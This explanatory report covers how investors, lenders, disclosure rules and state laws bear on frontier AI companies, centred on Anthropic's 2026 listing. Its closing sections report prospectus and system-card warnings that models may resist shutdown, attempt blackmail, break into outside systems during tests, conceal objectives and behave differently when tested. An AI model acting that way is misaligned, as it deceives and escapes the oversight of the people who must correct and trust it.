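His example is the Church of England, which set a five-year programme of engagement with oil and gas companies and led an investor coalition's talks with Shell. In 2021 Shell published a plan to move away from fossil fuels and put it to a shareholder vote. Two years later the Church's investment bodies concluded that none of the big oil companies they assessed was in line with the Paris climate agreement, and excluded Shell and ten others. They promised to reconsider any company that later met their criteria.

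The threat may have helped produce Shell's plan, but the Church judged that the companies had not changed enough, and we can't tell from one case what Shell would have done without the threat. The promise to reconsider is useful because it gives a company something to gain after the sale, much as Edmans and colleagues recommend.

A fund that tracks an index can't easily make such a threat, and the company knows it.

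### New York's letter to Anthropic

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, tried to influence Anthropic before it entered the index that his funds track. In October 2026 he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the company's listing. Amodei had recently called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the company should be just as prudent about when it sold shares to the public.

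He wanted Anthropic to set up governance that matched the risks its own researchers had described. According to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026), he thought the voluntary safety accord AI companies signed at the White House in September was insufficient. He also had a financial reason, since a catastrophic accident after the listing would be disastrous for the shares.

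Levine had little leverage over Anthropic because his funds had only $7 million of their $330 billion in it, through private equity funds. That would change once Anthropic joined the Russell 3000. The index counts only shares that the public can trade, so Anthropic would initially count for the roughly $80 billion of shares it sold. If the funds keep $100 billion in the index and its shares are worth $70 trillion in total, the city would hold about $115 million of Anthropic. If the company's whole value of about $1.5 trillion eventually counted, the holding would be about $2 billion.

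Teleborsa reports that Anthropic opened talks with Levine's office, but the company is not known to have replied publicly to his request for a pause. On 15 October it announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get the same access to its systems as its employees have (金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026)). This was probably not a concession to Levine, because Amodei had proposed outside evaluators a month earlier.

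Anthropic's listing went ahead on 19 November. The index provider MSCI scheduled the company to join its global indexes at the end of that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The fund-research company Morningstar expected the Russell indexes to follow in December. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq* reports that the S&P 500 admits only companies that have been profitable over the past year, which should keep Anthropic out for at least another year. A pension fund that tracks the S&P 500 therefore has longer to decide what to ask of the company than one that tracks the Russell 3000.

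Levine had already pressed SpaceX about its governance before it listed. In May he joined the New York State comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, in objecting to the company's reported plans for dividing control (NYC Comptroller (2026)). The three were together responsible for more than $1 trillion. SpaceX went public a month later with power concentrated in its founder, Elon Musk.

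### How much of public pensions depends on AI?

The Equable Institute estimates that American state and local pension funds have 9 to 11 per cent of their assets in AI-related shares, based on total assets of $6.42 trillion at the end of June 2026. The funds' largest single holding was $47.3 billion of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

CalPERS owned 46 million Nvidia shares in June, down from about 76 million six months earlier. If it kept them all, their value fell from about $11 billion on 6 October to $5.8 billion on 20 November, UA.News reports. Nvidia's chief executive resigned during that period, and the shares recovered part of the loss after the board reinstated him.

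Anthony Randazzo, the institute's director, says the funds have no obvious strategy for limiting their losses in a long slump. When pension assets fall in value, taxpayers may have to contribute more or accept cuts in public services. He calls for funds to check and publish their exposure because of this financial risk, not because of dangerous systems. Publication could still help members who care about safety, since they can't ask how their fund voted at a company unless they know it owns the shares.

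A list of directly held shares would not be enough, because it would have missed New York's $7 million in Anthropic and any loans a pension fund makes to AI companies through private credit funds. Useful reports would also list what those funds own and how the pension fund voted on AI.

Even if all these pension funds voted together, they could rarely win a shareholder vote on their own. If AI-linked shares are worth about $20 trillion, the funds own only 3 or 4 per cent of them. They would have to persuade the large asset managers, which have been backing fewer environmental and social proposals.

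### What have shareholders asked for?

Few of the recent proposals on AI concern the dangers of frontier systems. Those about harm mostly deal with surveillance, misinformation or human rights, while a newer group concerns whether the spending on data centres will be profitable.

| Company and year | Request | Main concern | Support or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Data on the company's human rights checks | Harm to others | 4.5% of all votes, about 11.9% of independent votes |
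| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks from governments' use of its cloud and AI | Harm to others | Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced support before the vote |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2026 | Explain how climate promises fit with the growth of data centres | Environmental harm | Failed at Meta; support fell at Amazon |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, 2027 | Report on the return from AI spending | Returns | Filed in November 2026 |

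Outside shareholders can do little at Alphabet, as the 2025 figures in CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* show. Assuming the insiders all voted against the proposal, independent investors cast only about 38 per cent of the votes, so it would have failed even if all of those investors had supported it.

In 2026 a group of investors managing $1.15 trillion wrote to Alphabet in support of the proposal on government use. They were worried about the company's work for US immigration authorities and its cloud contract with Israel. Alphabet had already urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, arguing that another report would duplicate what it published. Norway's fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*), also supported the campaign. Its support brought more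 publicity but could not overcome the founders' votes.

One Alphabet proposal came closer to addressing frontier safety. Its sponsors wanted the board's audit committee to oversee the responsible development of AI and its risks to human rights, according to *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a record kept by PRI, a network of responsible investors. Another would have had outsiders assess the risk of AI misinformation (Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*). Neither would have limited the training of more powerful models.

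All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 14 per cent of the company but casts about 61 per cent of the votes, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times. Three months later Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders had identified an expensive problem but could not make the company deal with it.

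Amazon and Microsoft don't have special founders' shares, so proposals there have a better chance. News coverage of AI proposals at the two companies mostly omits what percentage of the vote they received, which makes it hard to judge how close they come to passing. Some proposals never reach a vote. In early 2026 Amazon was preparing to leave at least seven off its ballot, at least one of them about AI. *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had stopped deciding most disputes over which proposals companies could exclude.

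The SEC has since proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, got Microsoft to agree to preserve its shareholders' right to put proposals on the ballot through 2027, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). Without the rule, investors at other companies would have to rely on similar agreements or pay for their own campaigns.

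### Proposals about returns

The SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, filed shareholder proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It asks Amazon's board to report what the company earns on its data centres, its own AI models and its investments in AI laboratories, and how much future revenue Amazon needs to match its returns of the past ten years.

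SOC Investment Group (2026) supports the request with Amazon's own figures. The company's capital expenditure grew from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, and it has another $267 billion of commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. The statement does not mention dangerous systems.

Such a report could still affect safety by changing how much Amazon spends. Shareholders might demand fewer data centres if it showed poor returns, which would slow the growth of compute, but they might want more if it showed excellent returns. Someone who supports the proposal in order to slow AI down is therefore relying on the returns being poor.

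SOC Investment Group also opposed Anthropic's listing. On 21 October it asked three of the banks selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale, and in November it urged pension funds to be cautious. SOC's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions the laboratories' own warnings of existential risk, but its case to investors is based on long-term returns and weak governance.

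### Who can outvote the public?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot win a vote against its founders. Under the prospectus, a single Class F share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders run, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. If every Class A shareholder supported a safety proposal and the founders opposed it, the proposal would lose by 49.9 to 50.1 per cent.

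The founders' share keeps the same voting power however many new shares Anthropic sells. It lapses 450 days after a 90-day period in which fewer than three founders remain, or if a large majority of the founders choose to give it up. The filing describes the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so.

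The trust is not fully independent of the founders either. Writing on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who hold another special class of share. He also thinks the trust looks "like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Public investors have only limited means of overriding Anthropic's trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of the company's investors could end the trust. Under the terms of the listing, taking back the trust's board seats would require 85 per cent of all Class A shares, even after the founders' share had lapsed. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would by then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

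These arrangements can protect safety as well as prevent shareholders from demanding it. If most investors cared only about profit, they might vote to stop expensive testing, and the founders could block them. The filing warns that Anthropic may make decisions that reduce the value of its shares. But the founders can go ahead with a dangerous model when shareholders want a delay, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying the company will not slow down on its own. Whether outside votes would make Anthropic safer therefore depends on whether its founders or its investors care more about the danger.

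The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints OpenAI's directors. The current arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic quoted by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure makes it hard to list at a good price. Investors could therefore end up weakening the foundation without voting on it, by refusing to pay the price OpenAI wants.

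### Conditions on new money

Investors who provide new money have more leverage than those who vote, because the company wants that money. A lender owns no shares but can negotiate reporting duties, vetoes and penalties before making the loan. The company is then contractually bound by these terms, whereas a board can ignore an advisory vote.

Suppose a group of lenders agrees to provide $5 billion in five instalments of $1 billion, on condition that independent evaluators keep their access to the borrower's models. If the borrower ends that access, the lenders can withhold the next instalment. They could also charge an extra percentage point of interest, which would cost the borrower $50 million a year on the full loan. Anthropic already gives METR such access, so accepting the condition would require little change, but it would make the access harder to withdraw later. A general duty to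 develop AI responsibly would be almost impossible to enforce.

Private credit funds and banks are best placed to impose such conditions. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and buyers of riskier debt usually expect more protection in the contract. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money in private credit, so they could write the condition into their agreements with fund managers. Venture and sovereign wealth funds could set the same condition when they buy shares privately, especially from OpenAI, which still raises its money that way. Chip and cloud suppliers probably have the most influence over the laboratories, but they earn more when a laboratory trains larger models.

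The 22 banks that arranged Anthropic's listing had less power than their role suggests. They earned more than half a billion dollars, but Anthropic could tell some of them how many bankers to assign. Demand for the shares was so strong that banks and investors had little choice but to accept Anthropic's terms, according to The Business Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

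Investors had a better opportunity two weeks earlier, when technology shares were falling and it was unclear whether the listing would go ahead that month. The Business Times' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* describes how prospective buyers used it to push for a lower valuation. None is known to have asked for safety conditions. A fund that wanted them would have needed the wording ready and other large buyers willing to insist on it, because Anthropic could otherwise have sold the shares to someone less demanding.

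Conditions on a loan last only until the borrower repays it, and the lender can waive them. If enforcing a safety condition might bankrupt a laboratory, a lender that mainly wants its money back has a strong reason to ignore a breach. A pension fund that cares about the condition itself would need a contract with the fund manager that gives it the right to block a waiver.

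## What must frontier AI companies tell investors, and what more is proposed?

Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange depends largely on what the law makes the company publish, because they can't insist on seeing its records first, as a lender can. US law requires listed companies to disclose a great deal and private ones very little, however large they are. Anthropic took on the duties of a listed company in November 2026, while OpenAI remains private.

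### What a listed company must publish

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration form with the SEC called the S-1, which contains the prospectus. People who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus is misleading about something important.

After listing, the company must publish an annual report, Form 10-K. It contains audited accounts, a description of major lawsuits, the managers' explanation of recent results and a "risk factors" section on what could go wrong. Shorter quarterly reports, on Form 10-Q, update the accounts. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027.

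A company must announce major news on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, rather than wait for its next report. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), the AI Disclosures Project's main policy paper, explains that some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require a filing. Other events, including cyberattacks since 2023, require one only if the company judges them important to investors.

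If thieves copy a listed laboratory's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company has four business days to file after it decides that the theft is important. For example, if the theft happens on a Monday and managers decide on Friday that it is important, they must file by the following Thursday.

The cyberattack rule covers damage to a company's own systems and information, so it would not clearly apply if a model escaped from a test and broke into someone else's computers. No item on the form specifically requires an AI company to announce that a model it is testing could help someone make a biological weapon.

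### What outsiders can learn about OpenAI

A private company avoids these reports mainly by selling its shares only to "accredited investors", who are mostly institutions and wealthy people. An exemption called Regulation D lets it raise unlimited sums from them. It files a short notice, Form D, which gives the amount raised and the names of its executives. Lying to the investors is still fraud, but they receive whatever information they can negotiate, usually on condition that they keep it confidential.

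A private company must start reporting like a listed one once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The limit was 500 shareholders of any kind until the JOBS Act raised it in 2012. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to pool investors' money for one purchase) counts as one shareholder. A laboratory with 400 direct shareholders and ten such vehicles, each with 300 investors, therefore legally has 410 shareholders, although 3,400 people have put money into it.

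Anthropic's public prospectus shows its revenue, its cash, what it owes its suppliers and who controls its votes. OpenAI has published no comparable document, so outsiders have to piece together its finances from its announcements, press leaks and the filings of listed companies that deal with it. For example, if a listed company owns a quarter of a private laboratory and reports a $2 billion loss on that stake, the laboratory probably lost about $8 billion. But the filing may not show whether the money went on training new models or on serving customers.

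OpenAI's lack of public financial disclosure also affects people who own none of its shares. Strauss and colleagues point out that OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD sharply raised those companies' share prices, although investors could not examine OpenAI's accounts. When OpenAI prepares to list, it can show the SEC a draft prospectus in private and publish it as little as 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

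The difference between the two laboratories is mainly about money and control. Both publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests, and neither does so because of securities law. Anthropic's listing helps investors compare the laboratories' debts much more than the safety of their models.

### Harm that never reaches the accounts

Most of what a listed company must disclose depends on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect.

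Suppose a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion learns that its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage to the public. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, its owners' expected loss is also $5 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of the company's value, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day. If it would have to pay for only a tenth, the expected loss is about 0.03 per cent. Courts use no fixed percentage to decide what is material and also consider the kind of fact involved, so lawyers could disagree about whether a 0.3 per cent loss is material. But the company could plausibly treat a 0.03 per cent loss as immaterial, even though the expected harm to the public is the same.

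The gap therefore widens as the company gets larger, because a risk that would be material to a small laboratory can be immaterial to Alphabet. It also widens as the damage grows beyond the value of everything the company owns, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A company can also keep a material fact secret unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission would make its other statements misleading. Anthropic warned of existential risk in its prospectus, but that general warning doesn't oblige it to publish a worrying test result.

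The SEC probably can't close this gap alone. Hester Peirce, one of its commissioners, argues that it has no authority to make companies disclose immaterial information unless Congress tells it to (Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*). Congress did so in 2010, when it ordered companies to report whether their products contained minerals that were financing war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A court later struck down part of the resulting rule because it forced companies to condemn their own products.

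European sustainability reporting standards take a broader approach called double materiality, under which a company reports its effects on people and the environment as well as on its profits. *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, suggests applying these and other existing standards to AI. The coalition thinks companies need better guidance on existing standards rather than a new one.

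### The AI Disclosures Project's plan

Strauss and colleagues would keep the materiality test and apply it to AI in more detail. They published their plan in October 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies.

The SEC would begin with guidance on which AI events are likely to be material. Examples include a major outage, an error that requires a company to compensate many customers, the loss of an outside model that a product depends on, and significant changes to safety guardrails. Guidance isn't binding, but the SEC's 2011 guidance on cybersecurity influenced what companies reported and prepared them for the binding rule in 2023.

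It would then add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. A company would have to file when an AI failure materially affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. For example, a bank would report the loss if its model mispriced thousands of loans. A laboratory would not have to file under this item just because it discovered that its model had a dangerous ability.

The annual report would also include a permanent section on AI. Companies would explain how they test and monitor their systems, who is accountable for them, and which cloud companies, data sources and outside models they could not easily replace. Standard electronic tags would make the answers easier to compare. The SEC would support these requirements by prosecuting false claims about AI.

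None of these duties would apply to OpenAI without a further change. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose counting the investors behind each special purpose vehicle, and more employees, as shareholders. They would also make a company report as if it were listed, without having to list its shares, once it had, for example, raised $1 billion under Regulation D or reached 250 shareholders. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026.

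The plan rests partly on a study of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Two-thirds of those that could be classified were positive in tone, and few mentioned safety. A small language model classified the filings, and companies' use of the form to announce deals could also explain the result. The filings also don't show how many serious incidents went unreported. The study gives better support to the proposed section in the annual report. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet made only 56 of the filings between them, perhaps because few single events are material to companies of that size.

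In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), Strauss and O'Reilly distinguish the fear of a runaway superintelligence from the ordinary risks of a commercial product, and argue that only the ordinary risks belong in company filings. Their plan therefore offers less to someone worried about catastrophe, though its item on safety guardrails could still be useful. A listed laboratory that loosened its limits on dangerous requests might have to tell investors if the change exposed it to lawsuits or regulatory action.

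### The case against a special rule

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, thinks the existing rules are enough. They already require a company to disclose how AI affects its results, risks and business model if the effect is material. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) warned against writing detailed requirements for every "new thing". In July 2026 he added that years of accumulated rules had made reports expensive to prepare and so long that many investors ignore them (*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, 2026).

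Cost is a weak objection to the rule for Anthropic, but a stronger one for the thousands of ordinary companies that use AI and would also have to comply. The rule may also discourage laboratories that have not yet listed from doing so, because every new duty on listed companies gives private ones another reason to stay private, where outsiders learn even less about them. The number of companies on US exchanges has fallen from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700. Strauss and colleagues' proposal to make large private companies report would remove that reason to stay private, but it would require a bigger change in the law than any other part of their plan.

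Both sides complain about boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers copy from one report to the next. In their 2024 annual reports, 56 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, named AI as a risk. Most gave little detail, and SEC staff repeatedly wrote to companies asking for more. Strauss and colleagues blame a lack of guidance. But companies also have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger, because a warning helps their defence if investors later sue. A compulsory section could therefore produce more boilerplate. It would be more useful if it required facts that differ between companies, such as the name of a supplier that a product can't do without.

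Peirce adds that companies may describe AI differently because they use it differently. She also fears that if companies had to disclose whether their boards oversee AI, some would set up a pointless committee to avoid looking careless.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection for frontier laboratories. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose more about the models they use internally, but accept that this has dangers. If a laboratory reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, rivals may speed up their own work. A detailed account of its safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend), get round them. As with compute contracts, laboratories could publish only summaries. Charnock and colleagues would share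 the details with regulators and trusted evaluators, but not investors.

### What the SEC has done

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests but can't make rules, backed the recommendation on AI disclosure by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Atkins had rejected the idea in his remarks earlier that day.

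The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if at all, and report its material effects on their operations and consumer products. Only 15 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI, according to Mondaq's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The recommendation was meant for every company that uses AI, and it would not have required AI laboratories to report dangerous capabilities.

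As of early December 2026, the SEC is not known to have proposed any rule based on it. The SEC's public discussion of AI in November was about how financial firms use the technology (Alois, *SEC And AI*, 2026). The SEC's main proposals would reduce what listed companies report, for example by letting them publish results twice a year instead of every quarter. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the proposals in early 2027 and doubts that they would all survive a change of president.

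The fullest reporting duties fall on "large accelerated filers", a category that companies can now enter after 12 months of reporting. Another proposal, the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), would raise this to 60 months. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* explains that this would apply whatever the value of a company's shares. If the rule takes effect as proposed, Anthropic would apparently have lighter duties until late 2031, despite its size. It would not need an auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls, and it could disclose less about executives' pay.

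The proposal would also give Anthropic the concessions now available to small companies, which include permission to leave risk factors out of the annual report. If the final rule kept that concession unchanged, Anthropic could omit risk factors too, but it would have a good reason to include them because they give protection against lawsuits.

### Laws that make developers report danger

Safety laws use a different test from securities law. Under California's SB 53, the test is whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The hypothetical model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage would fall within that definition even if its developer never had to pay anyone. The law applies to both private and listed companies.

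Three states had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They include New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and handling severe risks. ARI criticizes these laws for requiring a framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate.

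| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Forms 10-K and 10-Q | Listed companies | Accounts, main risks, major lawsuits | Everyone |
| SEC Form 8-K | Listed companies | Major events, usually within four business days | Everyone |
| SEC Form D | Private companies using Regulation D | Amount raised, names of executives | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Everyone for the framework and model reports; state officials for the rest |
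| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | Everyone for the framework; state officials for incidents |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers that supply models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Summary of training data, risk assessments, serious incidents | Everyone for the data summary; mainly EU officials for the rest |
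| ARI's proposal | Developers that train with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spend $100 million a year on training | Quarterly reports on how far AI is automating AI research, and major changes within four business days | Federal officials, with public summaries on safety |

An investor can use the public documents to estimate delays to new models. If a framework commits a laboratory to hold back any model that passes a test of hacking ability, and its latest model came close, the next one may reach customers late or only in a restricted form. A company that weakens its framework may sell models sooner but face a greater chance of lawsuits later. The investor can also check whether a company describes the same dangers to its shareholders as to the public. Once a company is listed, people who bought its shares could bring a fraud claim over a misleading safety document.

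Investors normally can't see the reports that would reveal most about current danger, which go to officials. These include a laboratory's incident reports to California and its summaries of the risk from using its own models internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what information developers should give about internal use, so even officials may not learn much about it.

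The penalties are also too small to make danger a financial concern for shareholders. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

ARI copied its timetable from the SEC's quarterly reports and Form 8-K, but its reports would go confidentially to the government instead of to investors. This would avoid the trade-secret problem, cover OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and include dangers that are immaterial to profits, though it would do little to inform the people deciding whether to fund the work. For the gravest risks, officials are probably the more useful audience, because they can act on a report directly, while shareholders can only sell, vote or complain.

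### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act against a private company through consumer law, which forbids misleading customers. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Some of the states allege that OpenAI collected children's data unlawfully.

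OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said no system is perfect. He pointed to protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said the company would keep improving them with experts. OpenAI also offered to work with states on what it called "realistic" AI policies. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The states sued separately in their own courts and also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health. They want damages, fines and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. Such an order would go far beyond disclosure and could restrict the company's research.

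The suits concern what OpenAI told its customers, and coverage of them mentions no claim that it deceived investors. They could still lead OpenAI to tell investors more. A large fine or a ban on some research would make harm to the public costly to the company, and therefore material to investors. If OpenAI goes public while the cases are open, it will probably have to describe them in its prospectus and estimate what they could cost.

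## Does disclosing danger change where money goes?

Disclosure has moved money when it gave savers a simple score and they could easily switch to a better-scoring investment. It has also made some companies cleaner or safer without moving much money, because managers changed how they ran their plants once the figures appeared in their financial reports. Anthropic's disclosure was vaguer. Its prospectus warned that AI might endanger humanity, and investors bought more than $80 billion of its shares.

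### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic published its registration form on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length alone means little, since companies commonly list every risk they can think of, as the listings expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

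The contents were less usual, with Anthropic warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It said future models might resist being shut down or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

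Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the filing's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to list. But Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks Anthropic played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The warnings were extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than the public statements of Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

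### Which warnings could an investor check?

Investors seem to pay more attention to specific warnings. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often American companies' risk sections named particular people, places, organisations, dates and sums. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections. This is only a correlation, and companies with more news to report may also write more specifically.

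Anthropic's existential warning, as quoted in the press, gives no probability, date or threshold that would let an investor tell whether the danger had grown. Its financial disclosures were more specific. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion of which came from revaluing notes and similar instruments it had issued to raise funds, and it named its main compute contracts.

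Some of the safety warnings fall between these extremes. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models got into real outside computer systems during tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). An investor can ask how often this happened and whether it has happened since. Anthropic also reported that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Later test results could support or contradict that.

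About a month before the public filing, Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* described a related warning from a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is more useful to investors than the warning about extinction, because it gives them reason to put less trust in every good test result the company publishes.

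Anthropic's prospectus was vaguer about blackmail than documents the company had already released. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company described blackmail as something future systems might do and did not allege that Claude does it now. But in its May 2025 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had reported attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one fictional scenario. Although the scenario was contrived, investors can at least compare that figure with the next model's.

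### How investors received the warnings

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold them at $83. The company and its founders raised $81.3 billion, and the total reached $93.5 billion once the banks used their option to buy more. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17.

Several indicators show what people thought the shares were worth before then. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) worked out the board's valuation from a footnote about donated shares and collected two estimates from private trading. The later prices in the table come from Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026), MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* and finanzen.at's *Where Will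 Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | What the price is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | $71.43 | The board's valuation, reduced because the shares were hard to sell |
| 9 October | $85.10 | Private trading, from Nasdaq Private Market |
| Just after the filing of 26 October | About $90.80 | Private trading, from a different data provider |
| 18 November | $83 | Price in the public offering |
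| 19 November | $97.17 | Close on the first day |
| 20 November | $88.24 | During trading |
| About 25 November | About $80.50 | During trading |
| 30 November | $106.45 | During trading |
| 2 December | $111.78 | Close |

The private estimates show no fall when Anthropic published its warnings. But the two providers use different methods, so the rise from $85.10 to $90.80 doesn't show that investors welcomed the filing either.

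Expectations of Anthropic's value fell before the listing, but reports give reasons other than the prospectus's warnings. In early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). They cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month. After the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, lost 6.4 per cent on 5 November, they talked of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The briefing and the prospectus came within weeks of each other, so the warnings could have contributed to the first cut. But the financial news was enough to move prices by itself. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's implied value fell by about 4 per cent when its third-quarter results came out.

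The fall on 5 November followed the Democrats' victory in elections to Congress. Investors feared that the party would restrict data centre construction, according to Income Magazine's *Investitorii reduc estimările privind evaluarea Anthropic la listarea pe bursă*, which relays CNBC. Public hostility to AI can therefore affect share prices through politics, though in this case investors were worried about restrictions on construction rather than on dangerous models.

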